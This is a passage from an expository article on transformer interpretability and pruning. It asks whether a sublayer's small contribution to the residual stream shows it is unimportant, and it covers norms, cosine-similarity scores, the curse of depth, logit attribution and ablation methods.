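# Sublayer contributions as a measure of importance in transformer models, and the limits of that measure

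## What a sublayer contributes and what it means for it to matter

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all current large language models. It splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, and turns that vector step by step into a prediction of the next token. At each step, a sublayer computes a new vector, and the model adds it to the existing one. A sublayer is either an attention module or a small feed-forward network called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron).

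Anyone who can run the model can record these added vectors and measure their lengths. Some are very short compared with the vector they are added to. Interpretability researchers, who study how models compute their answers, have concluded that the sublayers producing these short vectors do little, and so have engineers who want smaller models. The question is whether a consistently small output justifies treating a sublayer as unimportant.

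### The running sum

The model first looks up an embedding, a learned vector, for each token. This vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) called the vector at each position the residual stream and described it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. A layer (or block) is one attention sublayer followed by one MLP sublayer. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so it makes 192 additions to the residual stream at every token.

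Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write out what layer $l$ does to the stream $h_l$:

$$a_l = \mathrm{Attn}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(h_l))$$

$$\hat{h}_l = h_l + a_l$$

$$m_l = \mathrm{MLP}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(\hat{h}_l))$$

$$h_{l+1} = \hat{h}_l + m_l$$

The vectors $a_l$ and $m_l$ are the contributions of the two sublayers. Their sum, $h_{l+1} - h_l$, is the contribution of the layer.

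Norm stands for a rescaling step. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the two common versions. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. RMSNorm, which Llama 2 uses, leaves out the subtraction. The design is called pre-normalization because the step comes before each sublayer. A sublayer therefore receives the direction of the stream but almost no information about its length. If $h_l$ doubles, $a_l$ stays practically the same, but it is added to a vector twice as long.

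Both contributions are sums. An attention sublayer consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head assigns weights to the current and earlier tokens, takes a weighted sum of their vectors, and passes the result through learned matrices. $a_l$ is the sum of the heads' outputs. The MLP multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a non-linear function to each resulting number (these numbers are its neurons), and multiplies by a second matrix. So $m_l$ is the sum, over all neurons, of each neuron's value times a fixed vector of weights.

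After the last of $L$ layers, the model normalizes the stream once more and multiplies it by an output matrix:

$$\mathrm{logits} = \mathrm{Norm}(h_L)\,W^{out}$$

The logits are raw scores, one for each token in the vocabulary, which softmax turns into probabilities. *Diversity of Transformer Layers* (2025) uses the fact that the logits split into a separate term for each sublayer once the scale factor of the final normalization is fixed. That term is the sublayer's direct effect on the output. But the sublayer's contribution is also part of the input to every later sublayer and can change what those sublayers add. Its total effect includes these indirect effects as well as the direct one, and the equations don't limit how much the total and direct effects can differ. The split into direct terms is exact only for the original run, because the scale factor depends on the sum of all contributions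 and changes if any one is removed.

*Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) describes pre-normalization as the default in modern language models and gives GPT-3, PaLM and LLaMA as examples. Not every model fits the equations. According to *LayerRoPE* (2026), Gemma 2 and GLM-4 normalize both the input and the output of each sublayer, and OLMo 2 normalizes only the output. Their streams are still running sums, with the normalized output as the contribution. Two model families from 2026 depart further. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a widened stream whose parts the model mixes with learned matrices at each step. Kimi K3, according to its announcement on the Kimi site, uses Attention Residuals. *Loopback Transformer* (2026) compares that design with the ordinary one. In it, a block's input is a weighted average of the embedding and earlier outputs, with weights that depend on their content. Under ordinary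 addition, every contribution enters the sum with a coefficient of one and keeps it. Where the coefficient varies with depth, the length of a contribution when it is written does not show how much of it a later layer receives.

### Norms, cosines and losses

The norm of a vector is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The cosine of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their norms. It is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

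The other measures concern the output. The log-probability of a token is the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives it, which is 0 when the probability is 1 and negative otherwise. Loss is the average negative log-probability of the actual next token across a text. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the actual next token a probability of one in eight has a loss of about 2.08 and a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely tokens.

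Norms can mislead even about a contribution's relative size, because a few entries of the residual stream can be so large that they account for most of its norm. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) points out that these "massive activations" stay roughly constant from input to input. A contribution that looks tiny beside the whole stream may still be sizeable beside the part that varies with the text.

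### Three senses of "matters"

Calling a sublayer important can mean that it changes the geometry of the representation, changes the model's behavior, or carries information that later parts of the model use. These are different claims, and testing them takes different measurements.

In the geometric sense, a contribution's importance depends only on how far it moves or turns the stream vector. This depends on both the contribution and the stream. A contribution of length 5, at right angles to the stream, turns a stream of length 100 by about 3 degrees but a stream of length 10 by about 27 degrees. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) argues that pre-normalization can for this reason limit a layer's effect, since the layer may produce an update that is "functionally weak" without being zero. This is a reason to treat small contributions as unimportant.

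A claim that a sublayer matters to a model's behaviour, meaning its outputs, has to specify the metric and the inputs. Suppose that without a certain sublayer the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 instead of 0.9. The loss on that token rises from 0.11 to 0.51, but accuracy doesn't change because the right answer is still the most likely one. On this input, the sublayer therefore matters if the metric is loss but not if it is accuracy.

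The informational sense comes from viewing the stream as a communication channel. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition that the components of a standard pre-normalization model have no other channel across layers and positions. Elhage and colleagues observed that layers can send different information to different later layers by writing in different subspaces (sets of directions within the larger space), and that what a layer writes persists until another layer deletes it. *Talking Heads* found an example in GPT-2, where the model represents features in low-rank subspaces, which span only a few directions, and later layers read those features. A message of this kind need not take up much of the stream's length. Elhage and colleagues also saw hints that some neurons and heads delete old information by writing its negative. Such a contribution may be long and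 add no new information, but still matter because it removes information that later layers could otherwise read.

*Beyond Importance* (2026) makes a related distinction between how important a component is and what content it carries. Its experiments, in GPT-2 small and Qwen2.5-1.5B, pair each prompt with a similar one and swap the vectors that components write on the two prompts. Swapping one vector changes that component's contribution but leaves the rest of the running sum intact at that point, which makes it possible to test what content the component carries.

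An experiment by Csordás and colleagues shows that these senses of importance can disagree in a real model. They ran Llama 3.1 70B on ten problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics questions, skipping one layer at a time and measuring how much the contributions of later layers and the output probabilities changed. In the second half of the network, the contributions were small relative to the stream, except in the last few layers. Skipping a layer there also had little influence on what later layers computed. These layers looked minor by the geometric and informational standards, but they were as important for the output predictions as the earlier ones. They conclude that the late layers mostly refine the prediction for the current token, each more or less independently of the others.

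Ten problems of one type are limited evidence. The reported effect is also the maximum over tokens and prompts, so it shows that each late layer has a large effect in at least one case, which is weaker than showing a large effect on average. Even one such case is a problem for inferring that a layer is unimportant because its contribution is small.

### Who draws the inference, and why

In a network with hundreds of sublayers, researchers need some way to decide where to look first, and the size of each contribution seems a reasonable guide because it is easy to compute. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) built on a "norm-based analysis" from the year before, which splits the output of an attention block into one vector per input token and uses the norm of each vector to measure that token's contribution. *Observable Propagation*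 (2023) applied similar reasoning to feature vectors, which describe what a computational path responds to in a given task, and called their norms "a fast and reasonable guess" at which components will matter most.

Earlier work had observed that the last layers often barely update the residual stream. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) inferred from this that early layers determine the final prediction and later layers mostly pass it along. That inference treats the size of a layer's update as a measure of its effect on the output, and the results for Llama 3.1 70B are hard to reconcile with it.

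Engineers have a more practical motive. Structured pruning makes a trained model smaller by deleting whole components, such as layers, and engineers want to delete those whose removal does the least harm. A popular criterion is the cosine-similarity score, which is one minus the cosine between a layer's input and its output, averaged over tokens. Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, trace the idea through a series of studies that all assume a layer is less relevant if it makes minimal changes to its input. They reject this assumption but acknowledge that the cosine method is much faster than testing layers by removal. It scores every layer in one run of the model per calibration text, whereas removing each of $N$ layers in turn takes $N$ runs per text. Pruning a quarter of LLaMA-3-8B on the same type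 of GPU took under 9 minutes on average with the cosine method and 4.6 hours with the removal test. They also grant that pruning by cosine has worked well when the pruning isn't aimed at a particular task.

After pruning a sublayer, an engineer tests the model on benchmarks, which reveal a bad deletion if they happen to cover the ability it damaged. A researcher who ignores a sublayer because its output is small may never return to it, and so may never find out whether that was a mistake.

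### The inference in four steps

Spelled out, the reasoning from a small output to unimportant parameters runs as follows:

1. On a sample of texts, the sublayer's measured contribution is small.
2. The contribution is small on all relevant inputs.
3. Removing the sublayer would change the model's behaviour little.
4. The parameters inside the sublayer are unimportant.

A sublayer can be removed safely if its contribution is exactly zero on every input, because every later computation stays the same. This limiting case is much of the reason it seems plausible that a sublayer with a small contribution can also be removed. The difficulty is knowing how far from zero the contribution can be before the limiting case is no longer a reliable guide.

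The opening measurement depends on how we define size and how we combine values from many tokens into one figure. A contribution is usually called "small" if it has a low relative norm (its length divided by the length of the stream it joins) or if its layer has a low score based on cosine similarity. These two measures can disagree.

Generalizing from the sample to all relevant inputs requires assuming that the sample contains the cases in which the sublayer would be active. Even if it does, an average can obscure them. If a sublayer's relative norm is 0.01 on 999 tokens and 1 on the thousandth, its mean is about 0.011, and hardly anyone would investigate it further. Csordás and colleagues took the maximum in their skipping experiments because the model might use some later layers only rarely. One also has to choose which inputs are relevant, since a model for translating contracts and a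 general assistant receive different inputs.

The move from size to removal assumes that the rest of the model responds mildly to small changes. Write $c$ for the contribution, $h$ for the stream without it, and $F$ for everything that the model does afterwards. Removal by zeroing replaces $F(h + c)$ with $F(h)$, and for small $c$

$$F(h + c) - F(h) \approx J\,c$$

where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of $F$ at $h$. The length of $c$ is only half of this expression. If later sublayers respond strongly to the direction in which $c$ points, a short vector can change the output a great deal, and if nothing responds to that direction, a long one can pass without effect. The claim is also incomplete until one states the metric, the inputs and what takes the place of the missing output (zeros, an average, or something else), because the measured damage can differ with each.

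The final step, from the whole sublayer to its parts, is difficult because $a_l$ and $m_l$ contain sums. Two heads can each write a long vector in nearly opposite directions, so that their sum is short and removing the sublayer may do no harm. Removing only one of the heads, however, leaves the other's long vector uncancelled. The step also assumes that a sublayer's importance does not depend on the rest of the model, but Hinostroza and colleagues found during pruning that removing one layer can raise or lower the importance of another. A good removal test on the right inputs is enough for an engineer who deletes a whole sublayer, but claiming that particular weights inside it contribute nothing requires evidence about those weights.

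## Measuring the size of a contribution

To judge a sublayer's importance from the size of its contribution, researchers measure the contribution vector's length, its length relative to the residual stream, how far it turns the stream, or how much it changes the score of a chosen output token.

### Absolute and relative norm

The absolute norm is the length of the vector that a sublayer adds to the residual stream at one token, $\|a_l\|$ for attention or $\|m_l\|$ for an MLP. It does not account for the vector's direction or for the stream itself. Omitting the stream matters most when comparing early layers with late ones, because the stream's norm usually grows with depth.

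Suppose that each layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to everything already in the stream. By Pythagoras' theorem, $n$ such vectors add up to a stream of length $\sqrt{n}$, so the next contribution has a relative norm of $1/\sqrt{n}$. The fifth contribution has a relative norm of 0.5 and turns the stream by 27 degrees, while the sixty-fifth has a relative norm of 0.125 and turns it by 7 degrees, even though their absolute norms are the same. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) makes the same calculation for independent random vectors and concludes that a layer needs an output of length about $\sqrt{L}$ to overwrite what $L$ earlier layers have written.

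Csordás and colleagues define the relative norm of attention, MLP and whole layer as

$$\frac{\|a_l\|}{\|h_l\|}, \qquad \frac{\|m_l\|}{\|h_l + a_l\|}, \qquad \frac{\|a_l + m_l\|}{\|h_l\|}$$

and average each over tokens. The value for the layer is not the sum of the other two, since $a_l$ and $m_l$ can partly cancel. This is the measure by which the late layers of Llama 3.1 70B looked small.

Late layers start training at a disadvantage. Csordás and colleagues point out that in an untrained model every sublayer's output has the same expected norm, because normalization gives every sublayer an input of the same size. Training can compensate by enlarging later layers' weights, but most training runs use weight decay, which penalizes large weights. *Learning in Compact Spaces* suggests that the growth occurs instead in the learned scale factor of each normalization step. Developers often exempt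 that factor from weight decay.

### How the stream grew in GPT-2 XL

In GPT-2 XL, an older model with 48 layers, sublayer outputs grow along with the residual stream. Between layers 5 and 41, the norm of the residual stream grows by about 4.5% per layer, to almost five times its initial size. The attention and MLP outputs grow at about the same rate, although attention seems to fall behind from around layer 30. Absolute norm therefore makes a layer near the end of this range appear to contribute several times as much as one near the beginning, even though their relative norms are similar. When the outputs are perpendicular unit vectors, absolute norm instead hides a real decline in relative size, because all the outputs have the same norm.

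If the stream's norm grows by a factor $g$ in one layer, the relative norms of the two contributions (their norms divided by the norm of the layer's input) must add up to at least $g - 1$, which is 0.045 here. The sum equals this minimum when both contributions point in the stream's direction. A layer that writes at right angles to the stream needs a relative norm of 0.30 to produce the same 4.5% growth. The contributions measured in GPT-2 XL are too small for perpendicular addition to explain the growth, so they must point partly along the stream.

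The weights are part of the cause. In each attention head, a pair of matrices determines what the head writes for a given input, and the norms of their products increase with depth at about the same rate as the attention outputs. When MLPs receive random inputs of a fixed length, their outputs also grow from layer to layer, and between layers 30 and 43 they grow at the same rate as on real text. The evidence for the MLPs is less clear, though, because random inputs produce much longer outputs than real ones, and none of the individual MLP weight matrices grows at the expected rate. The share of active neurons rises from layer 5 to about layer 20, which may explain some of the growth there.

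The reason training produces this pattern is a matter of conjecture. To delete old information, a layer would have to write its exact negative, which is hard because the layer doesn't receive the stream's norm. It would be easier to write new information with a slightly larger norm, which makes the old information smaller by comparison. In some models from the research group EleutherAI, however, the norm of the stream falls across some of the layers.

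### The cosine-similarity score

*ShortGPT* (2024) introduced the cosine-similarity score for pruning under the name Block Influence:

$$s_l = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{h_l \cdot h_{l+1}}{\|h_l\|\,\|h_{l+1}\|}\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over texts and tokens.

The score at a single token follows from the relative norm $r$ and the angle $t$ between the contribution $c$ and the stream $h$. Since $\|c\| = r\|h\|$,

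$$h \cdot (h + c) = \|h\|^2 (1 + r\cos t)$$

$$\|h + c\| = \|h\|\sqrt{1 + 2r\cos t + r^2}$$

Dividing the first by $\|h\|$ times the second gives

$$\cos(h, h + c) = \frac{1 + r\cos t}{\sqrt{1 + 2r\cos t + r^2}}$$

Some values show how the score behaves:

| Relative norm $r$ | Angle $t$ | Cosine | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90° (right angle) | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 0° (parallel) | 1 | 0 |
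| 0.5 | 90° | 0.894 | 0.106 |
| 0.5 | 120° | 0.866 | 0.134 |
| 0.5 | 180° (opposite) | 1 | 0 |

For small $r$, the score is close to $\tfrac{1}{2}r^2\sin^2 t$, so it falls with the square of the relative norm. A contribution a tenth as long as the stream scores at most about 0.005, which looks negligible. If the contributions are perpendicular unit vectors, the relative norm falls by a factor of 4 between the fifth contribution and the sixty-fifth, and the score falls by a factor of almost 14.

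A small relative norm guarantees a small score, since for $r$ below 1 the score can't exceed $1 - \sqrt{1 - r^2}$. The reverse doesn't hold, since the sublayer in the last row of the table halves the stream's length and scores zero. That score is partly reasonable, because normalization removes the stream's length from the next sublayer's input. But each later contribution is added to a stream half as long and so turns it further than it otherwise would, an effect the sublayer's score doesn't include.

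Csordás and colleagues therefore also report $\cos t$, the cosine between a sublayer's contribution and the residual stream it is added to. They read a value near zero as writing new features, a negative value as erasing features and a positive value as strengthening them. As they acknowledge, if a sublayer erases one feature while writing another, the cosine would show only the erasing. They also found that the cosine between the streams at neighboring layers of Llama 3.1 70B is often close to 1. They attribute this to all the vectors in a transformer tending to point in similar directions, and consider the contributions more informative.

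A large shared component, such as the massive activations, can also make the score understate a contribution. For example, a stream might have a part of length 10 that is the same for every text and a perpendicular part of length 1 that varies. A contribution of length 1 perpendicular to both parts would score 0.005, but it would score 0.29 if the constant part were subtracted first.

*The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines a related measure, angular distance, as the angle between two stream vectors divided by 180 degrees. For small perpendicular contributions it is proportional to $r$, not $r^2$, so small differences are easier to see. At one token it ranks layers exactly as the cosine does, but averages over many tokens can rank them differently. *Drop-Then-Recovery* (2026) describes a version for pruning several consecutive blocks at once,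 which compares the stream before the group with the stream after it. This accounts for cancellation between neighboring layers, which adding their separate scores would miss.

### The curse of depth

Sun and colleagues argue that small late contributions are a defect of pre-normalization. They use "curse of depth" to describe their observation that nearly half of the layers in models such as Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen are less effective than expected. They start from the variance $\sigma^2$ of the stream's entries, which equals the squared norm divided by the number of entries when their mean is zero. They derive that this variance grows at least linearly and at most exponentially with depth. The perpendicular unit vectors are an example of linear growth.

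The next step concerns how a sublayer's output depends on its input. Write $f$ for the attention or MLP computation. The derivative of the stream after the sublayer with respect to the stream before it is

$$I + \frac{\partial f}{\partial\,\mathrm{Norm}(h)} \cdot \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{Norm}(h)}{\partial h}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Normalization divides by $\sigma$, so its derivative shrinks as $1/\sigma$. Once the stream is long, a given change in it barely alters what the sublayer receives, and the whole expression approaches $I$. If $\sigma^2$ grows exponentially, the product of these derivatives over all layers stays below a fixed bound however many layers the model has. Sun and colleagues conclude that very deep layers behave almost like identity maps, which pass their input on unchanged.

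The mathematics doesn't fully support that conclusion. A derivative close to $I$ means that the contribution hardly responds to small changes in the stream, but the contribution can still be long. For example, adding a long constant vector to the stream gives a derivative of exactly $I$. The proof also assumes that stream vectors and weights are independent and normally distributed around zero, and it uses the same constants at every depth. GPT-2 XL fits these assumptions poorly because its contributions point partly along the stream and its attention weights grow with depth.

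The measurements are more persuasive, though they have some problems. Sun and colleagues plotted the derivatives of the residual blocks in LLaMA2-7B and found them increasingly close to diagonal in deeper layers. However, they averaged the matrices over tokens, which would also cancel off-diagonal entries whose sign varies from token to token. They report angular distances below 0.2 after layer 18 for DeepSeek-7B, and for Qwen3-8B nearly half of the layers are less than 0.2 from the preceding one. By their formula, 0.2 is a turn of 36 degrees. A perpendicular contribution would have to be almost three-quarters as long as the stream to turn it that far. For models trained with their remedy, they report distances above 0.6 between adjacent layers, which would mean that the running sum turns by more than a right angle at most layers. The plotted values may therefore be on a different scale,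 so the trend with depth is safer to use than the exact values.

The remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, multiplies the output of the normalization step in layer $l$ by $1/\sqrt{l}$, so layer 64 receives an input one-eighth as long as it otherwise would. In a model with 130 million parameters, the variance in the final layer rose to as much as 175 during ordinary training and to about 25 with scaling. Scaling lowered perplexity from 26.73 to 25.76 in that model and from 17.02 to 15.71 in one with a billion parameters. In a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens, it lowered the final loss from 2.69 to 2.50.

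These gains don't show that later layers contribute more. If a sublayer's output shrinks in proportion to its input, the perpendicular vectors now have lengths $1, 1/\sqrt{2}, 1/\sqrt{3}$ and so on. After 64 of them the stream has length 2.2 instead of 8, but the next contribution shrinks even more, so its relative norm is 0.057 instead of 0.125. Any relative gain for the later layers must come from how training adjusts the weights in response.

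Later experiments give reason to doubt that LayerNorm Scaling makes later layers more useful. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) examined it in models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters and found that it concentrates computation in earlier layers and does not improve the use of later ones. *LayerRoPE* compared several designs at depths of up to 512 layers, tuning the learning rate separately for each. LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, while ordinary pre-normalization kept improving up to 256 and got worse only at 512. LayerNorm Scaling does lower the loss at the depths Sun and colleagues tested, but that doesn't show that it makes better use of the second half of the layers.

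### Including the residual connection

How large attention appears depends heavily on what one compares it with. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* worked this out in 2021 for BERT and RoBERTa, older models that learn to fill in masked words and that normalize after each addition instead of before it. The study asked how much of a token's new vector comes from other tokens. Its context-mixing ratio is

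$$\frac{\|\text{part from other tokens}\|}{\|\text{part from other tokens}\| + \|\text{part from the token itself}\|}$$

The decomposition into parts is exact, because normalization, at its measured scale, distributes over a sum.

The researchers calculated the ratio in five ways for BERT-base on 992 passages from Wikipedia. Attention weights alone gave an average of 97.1%, as if each token's vector came almost entirely from its neighbors. Using the norms of the weighted vectors instead gave 85.2%. An earlier method, which assumes that the residual connection counts as much as attention, gave 48.6%. When the researchers measured the residual vector instead of assuming its size, they got 22.3%, and including the normalization step lowered this to 18.8%. The ratio for RoBERTa-base was 16.2%.

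Several factors may explain why attention adds so little. In BERT-base, its matrices shrink a typical input to about 0.88 of its length. Heads also tend to give large weights to tokens whose transformed vectors are short, so much of the attention goes to vectors that add little. The learned scale of the normalization step then shrinks the attention part further relative to the rest.

The 18.8% is an average over tokens and layers, across which the ratio ranges from 1.3% to 61.3%. The ratio was higher in models with fewer layers, at 37% in BERT-tiny and 15% in BERT-large. It also covers only one attention block at a time. The residual connection carries forward a vector that already contains whatever earlier blocks mixed into it, so the final vector can depend heavily on context even if the ratio is low in every block. The study also left out the MLPs.

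### Projection onto a logit

Norms and cosines treat all directions alike. Direct logit attribution instead measures how far a contribution moves the logit of a chosen token. Let $u_y$ be the column of the output matrix for token $y$, $\gamma$ the learned scale of the final normalization, and $\sigma(h_L)$ the number by which that step divides the final stream. The attribution of a contribution $c$ to token $y$ is

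$$\frac{(\gamma \odot c) \cdot u_y}{\sigma(h_L)}$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. LayerNorm also requires subtracting the mean of $c$'s entries first. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) uses this form and holds $\sigma(h_L)$ at the value from the original run. One can split the result further, as *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) does, by head and by the input token from which a head took its information.

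The result is positive if the contribution raises the logit and negative if it lowers it, whereas a norm doesn't distinguish the two cases. A rise in one logit doesn't make a token more probable if all the others rise equally, so researchers often use the difference between two logits. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) gives the example of a sentence in which the answer is either Mary or John. A component that always subtracts 1 from the logit for John adds 1 to the difference in favor of Mary, whatever the other components do, but its effect on Mary's probability depends on what the difference was before.

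Holding the divisor fixed is an approximation that can overstate a contribution. If a contribution points in the same direction as the rest of the stream and makes it 10% longer, the formula assigns it 9% of the logit ($0.1/1.1$). But removing the contribution wouldn't change the logit, because RMSNorm rescales the stream to the same length. For this reason, *READ* (2026), which develops attribution for a video model, argues that a contribution that only rescales the stream should get no credit. It therefore removes the component of the readout direction that points along the stream. That component made up 32–44% of the readout direction in its data.

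Estimates of how much the approximation matters differ. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) compared direct logit attribution with the direct effect measured by subtracting a head's output from the final stream and running the normalization again. In the original model, the average error across attention heads was about 49% of the effect (confidence interval 30–66%). In a version of the model without normalization, the two quantities are identical. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) found better support for the approximation. When it replaced the direct path from individual neurons to the logits, the results differed from the simple projection only in magnitude. The two findings are compatible if the approximation mostly gets the pattern right and the magnitudes wrong. It would then be better for choosing which components to examine than for measuring the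 size of each one's effect.

Even an exact version would measure only the direct effect. It would omit effects that pass through later layers, which matter most for early layers because they have the most layers after them. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) reports a bias affecting early-layer heads and corrects for it with a tuned lens, a learned map from each layer's stream to the final one. *Output-Aware Block Influence* (2026) applies a similar idea to the cosine score. It multiplies vectors by the average derivative of the final stream with respect to the stream at the layer being scored, then measures the rotation. A short contribution can then score highly if later layers amplify its direction. Because the derivative is averaged over a body of text, the method can still miss amplification that happens only on particular inputs.

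### Choices in practice

The first token of a text needs separate treatment because it can distort an average. In GPT-2 XL, its stream grows enormously in the early layers and then changes unlike any other token's. The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so if every text begins with the same start marker, that token's values are the same in every text. Suppose that a sublayer writes a vector of length 10 at each of ten tokens, and that the stream has length 3,000 at the first token and 100 at the other nine. The average of the ten ratios is 0.09, but the average contribution divided by the average stream length is 0.026. Without the first token, both methods give 0.1.

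Excluding tokens from a measurement can also leave out something the model needs. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, studied attention sinks, tokens (often the first) that receive a great deal of attention although they carry little meaning. They left sinks out of their main removal tests because deleting them does disproportionate damage. Their analysis suggests that sinks actively suppress information from other tokens. A measurement that excludes sinks describes how the model processes ordinary words and may capture little of this suppression.

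The maximum over tokens shows rare large values that the mean can hide, but it rises as the sample grows and a single odd token can determine it. Reporting a high percentile beside the mean gives some idea of how unusual the largest values are.

For attention heads, one also has to decide where to measure. A head first computes a weighted sum of value vectors in its own small space, and an output matrix then projects the result into the residual stream. The norm before this projection is not a meaningful measure of size, because multiplying a head's value matrix by 10 and dividing its output matrix by 10 would increase that norm tenfold without changing the function the model computes. Cunningham and Muça Cirone measure after the projection, where this rescaling has no effect. Attention weights are an even worse measure. For most of the models in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads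 in Pretrained LLMs* (2025), the average norm of a head's output was the best signal for finding dormant heads.

Finally, researchers can express a head's contribution as a share of its layer's attention output. If $o$ is that output, and a head gives weight $\alpha$ to a token with projected value vector $v$, Cunningham and Muça Cirone define the share as

$$\alpha \cdot \frac{\|v\|}{\|o\|} \cdot \cos(o, v)$$

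These shares sum to 1 over all heads and tokens in the layer. In four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the researchers ranked tokens by the absolute value of this measure and by three simpler ones, then removed the highest- or lowest-ranked tokens and recorded the change in perplexity. The full measure was best at identifying important and unimportant tokens, and attention weights alone were worst. Most of the improvement over weights multiplied by norms came from adding the cosine.

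The shares cannot be compared between layers. If a head is responsible for 40% of an attention output, and that output is 1% of the stream's length, the head accounts for only 0.4% of the stream. The shares are also hard to interpret when heads cancel each other. If one head writes a vector of length 10 and another writes one of length 9 in the opposite direction, the layer's output has length 1 and the shares are 10 and −9.

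## Removing a component and measuring the damage

Norms, angles and projections describe what a component writes. To find out how the model behaves without it, researchers run an ablation. They replace the component's output with a value that carries no information about the input and compare the result with an ordinary run. The difference is the ablation effect, and it depends on six choices:

1. The component, which can be a layer, a sublayer, a head or a single neuron, and the token positions at which to replace its output.
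2. The point in the computation where the replacement happens.
3. The replacement value.
4. The inputs.
5. The metric for comparing the two runs.
6. The controls, usually other components that the researcher ablates in the same way.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* recommends starting with large components and moving to smaller ones. This order takes fewer runs, but it can miss heads whose outputs cancel each other.

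### Where to intervene

To ablate a whole sublayer, one replaces $a_l$ or $m_l$ just before the model adds it to the residual stream. A single attention head takes more care. Let $z_i$ be the vector that head $i$ computes in its own small space, and $W_i$ the head's slice of the output matrix. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) gives each head a switch $\xi_i$, which is normally 1:

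$$a_l = \sum_i \xi_i\, z_i W_i$$

Setting $\xi_i$ to 0 removes head $i$'s contribution and nothing else.

In GPT-2 small, each of the 12 heads in a layer has a $z_i$ with 64 entries, and each head can write to all 768 entries of $a_l$. A 64-entry slice of $a_l$ is therefore not the output of a single head, even though 12 × 64 = 768. Zeroing a slice to remove one head removes those 64 entries from the outputs of all 12 heads and leaves the other 704 entries of the intended head's output in place.

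Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this mistake in existing code and measured its consequences. Huang gave GPT-2 small four common words, a full stop and the first three words again, so that the correct next word was the fourth. Huang then ablated each of the model's 144 heads by both methods and recorded how far the log-probability of the correct word fell. The effects measured by the two methods were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads had no heads in common. In the smaller DistilGPT2, the correlation was 0.001 and the lists again did not overlap. The faulty method's results can look reasonable because it does change the model's output. Huang therefore runs automatic tests beforehand to check that the intervention zeroes only the requested slice of the output matrix's input and that removing the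 intervention restores the original output.

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) also makes the replacement immediately before the output matrix, but uses a mean instead of zeros. Some of its models are looped, meaning they run the same layers several times, and the ablation covers one application of a head at a time. Removing 10% of the head applications in such a model is therefore not the same as removing 10% of the heads' parameters.

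### The replacement value

Let $A(x)$ be the component's output on input $x$. The common ablations replace it as follows:

| Ablation | Replacement for $A(x)$ |
|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros |
| Mean | The average of $A$ over a reference set of inputs |
| Resample | $A(x')$, where $x'$ is another input drawn at random |
| Counterfactual | $A(\pi(x))$, where $\pi(x)$ is an edited copy of $x$ without the information the task needs |
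| Optimal | The constant $a^*$ that gives the lowest expected loss |

Counterfactual ablation is only loosely an ablation. The edited copy still depends on the input $x$, so the replacement can carry some information about $x$.

García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) point out in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* that zero ablation is equivalent to deleting a component, because every component adds its output to the residual stream. Mean ablation is equivalent to replacing the component with a constant vector, or bias, which takes up very little memory. Only deleting the weights saves memory and computation. An experimental ablation leaves them in the model and makes it run slightly slower.

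To compare zero and mean ablation, *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into its mean $\mu$ and a part $\delta(x)$ that varies with the input. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only $\delta(x)$. The same split shows how far each replacement moves the residual stream at the point of removal. If $V$ is the average of $\|\delta(x)\|^2$ over the reference inputs, the average squared distance is

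- $\|\mu\|^2 + V$ for zero ablation,
- $V$ for mean ablation,
- $2V$ for resample ablation, because the original and the replacement vary independently.

The distance for zero ablation is the average squared norm of the contribution. If a component writes short vectors, any of these three ablations can therefore move the stream only a little, although the change may still strongly affect later layers. Optimal ablation has no such limit, since the constant with the lowest loss could be a long vector.

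A component that writes the same vector on every input has $V = 0$. Mean ablation then has no effect, but zero ablation can do great damage if later layers depend on that vector. Both results are correct. The component carries no information about the input, so an engineer could replace it with a bias, but could not simply delete it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) adds that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component. *Thinking Sparks!* deliberately uses zero ablation as an aggressive test, and takes a large effect as evidence only that the model needs the heads under complete removal.

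### Deleting information and inserting it

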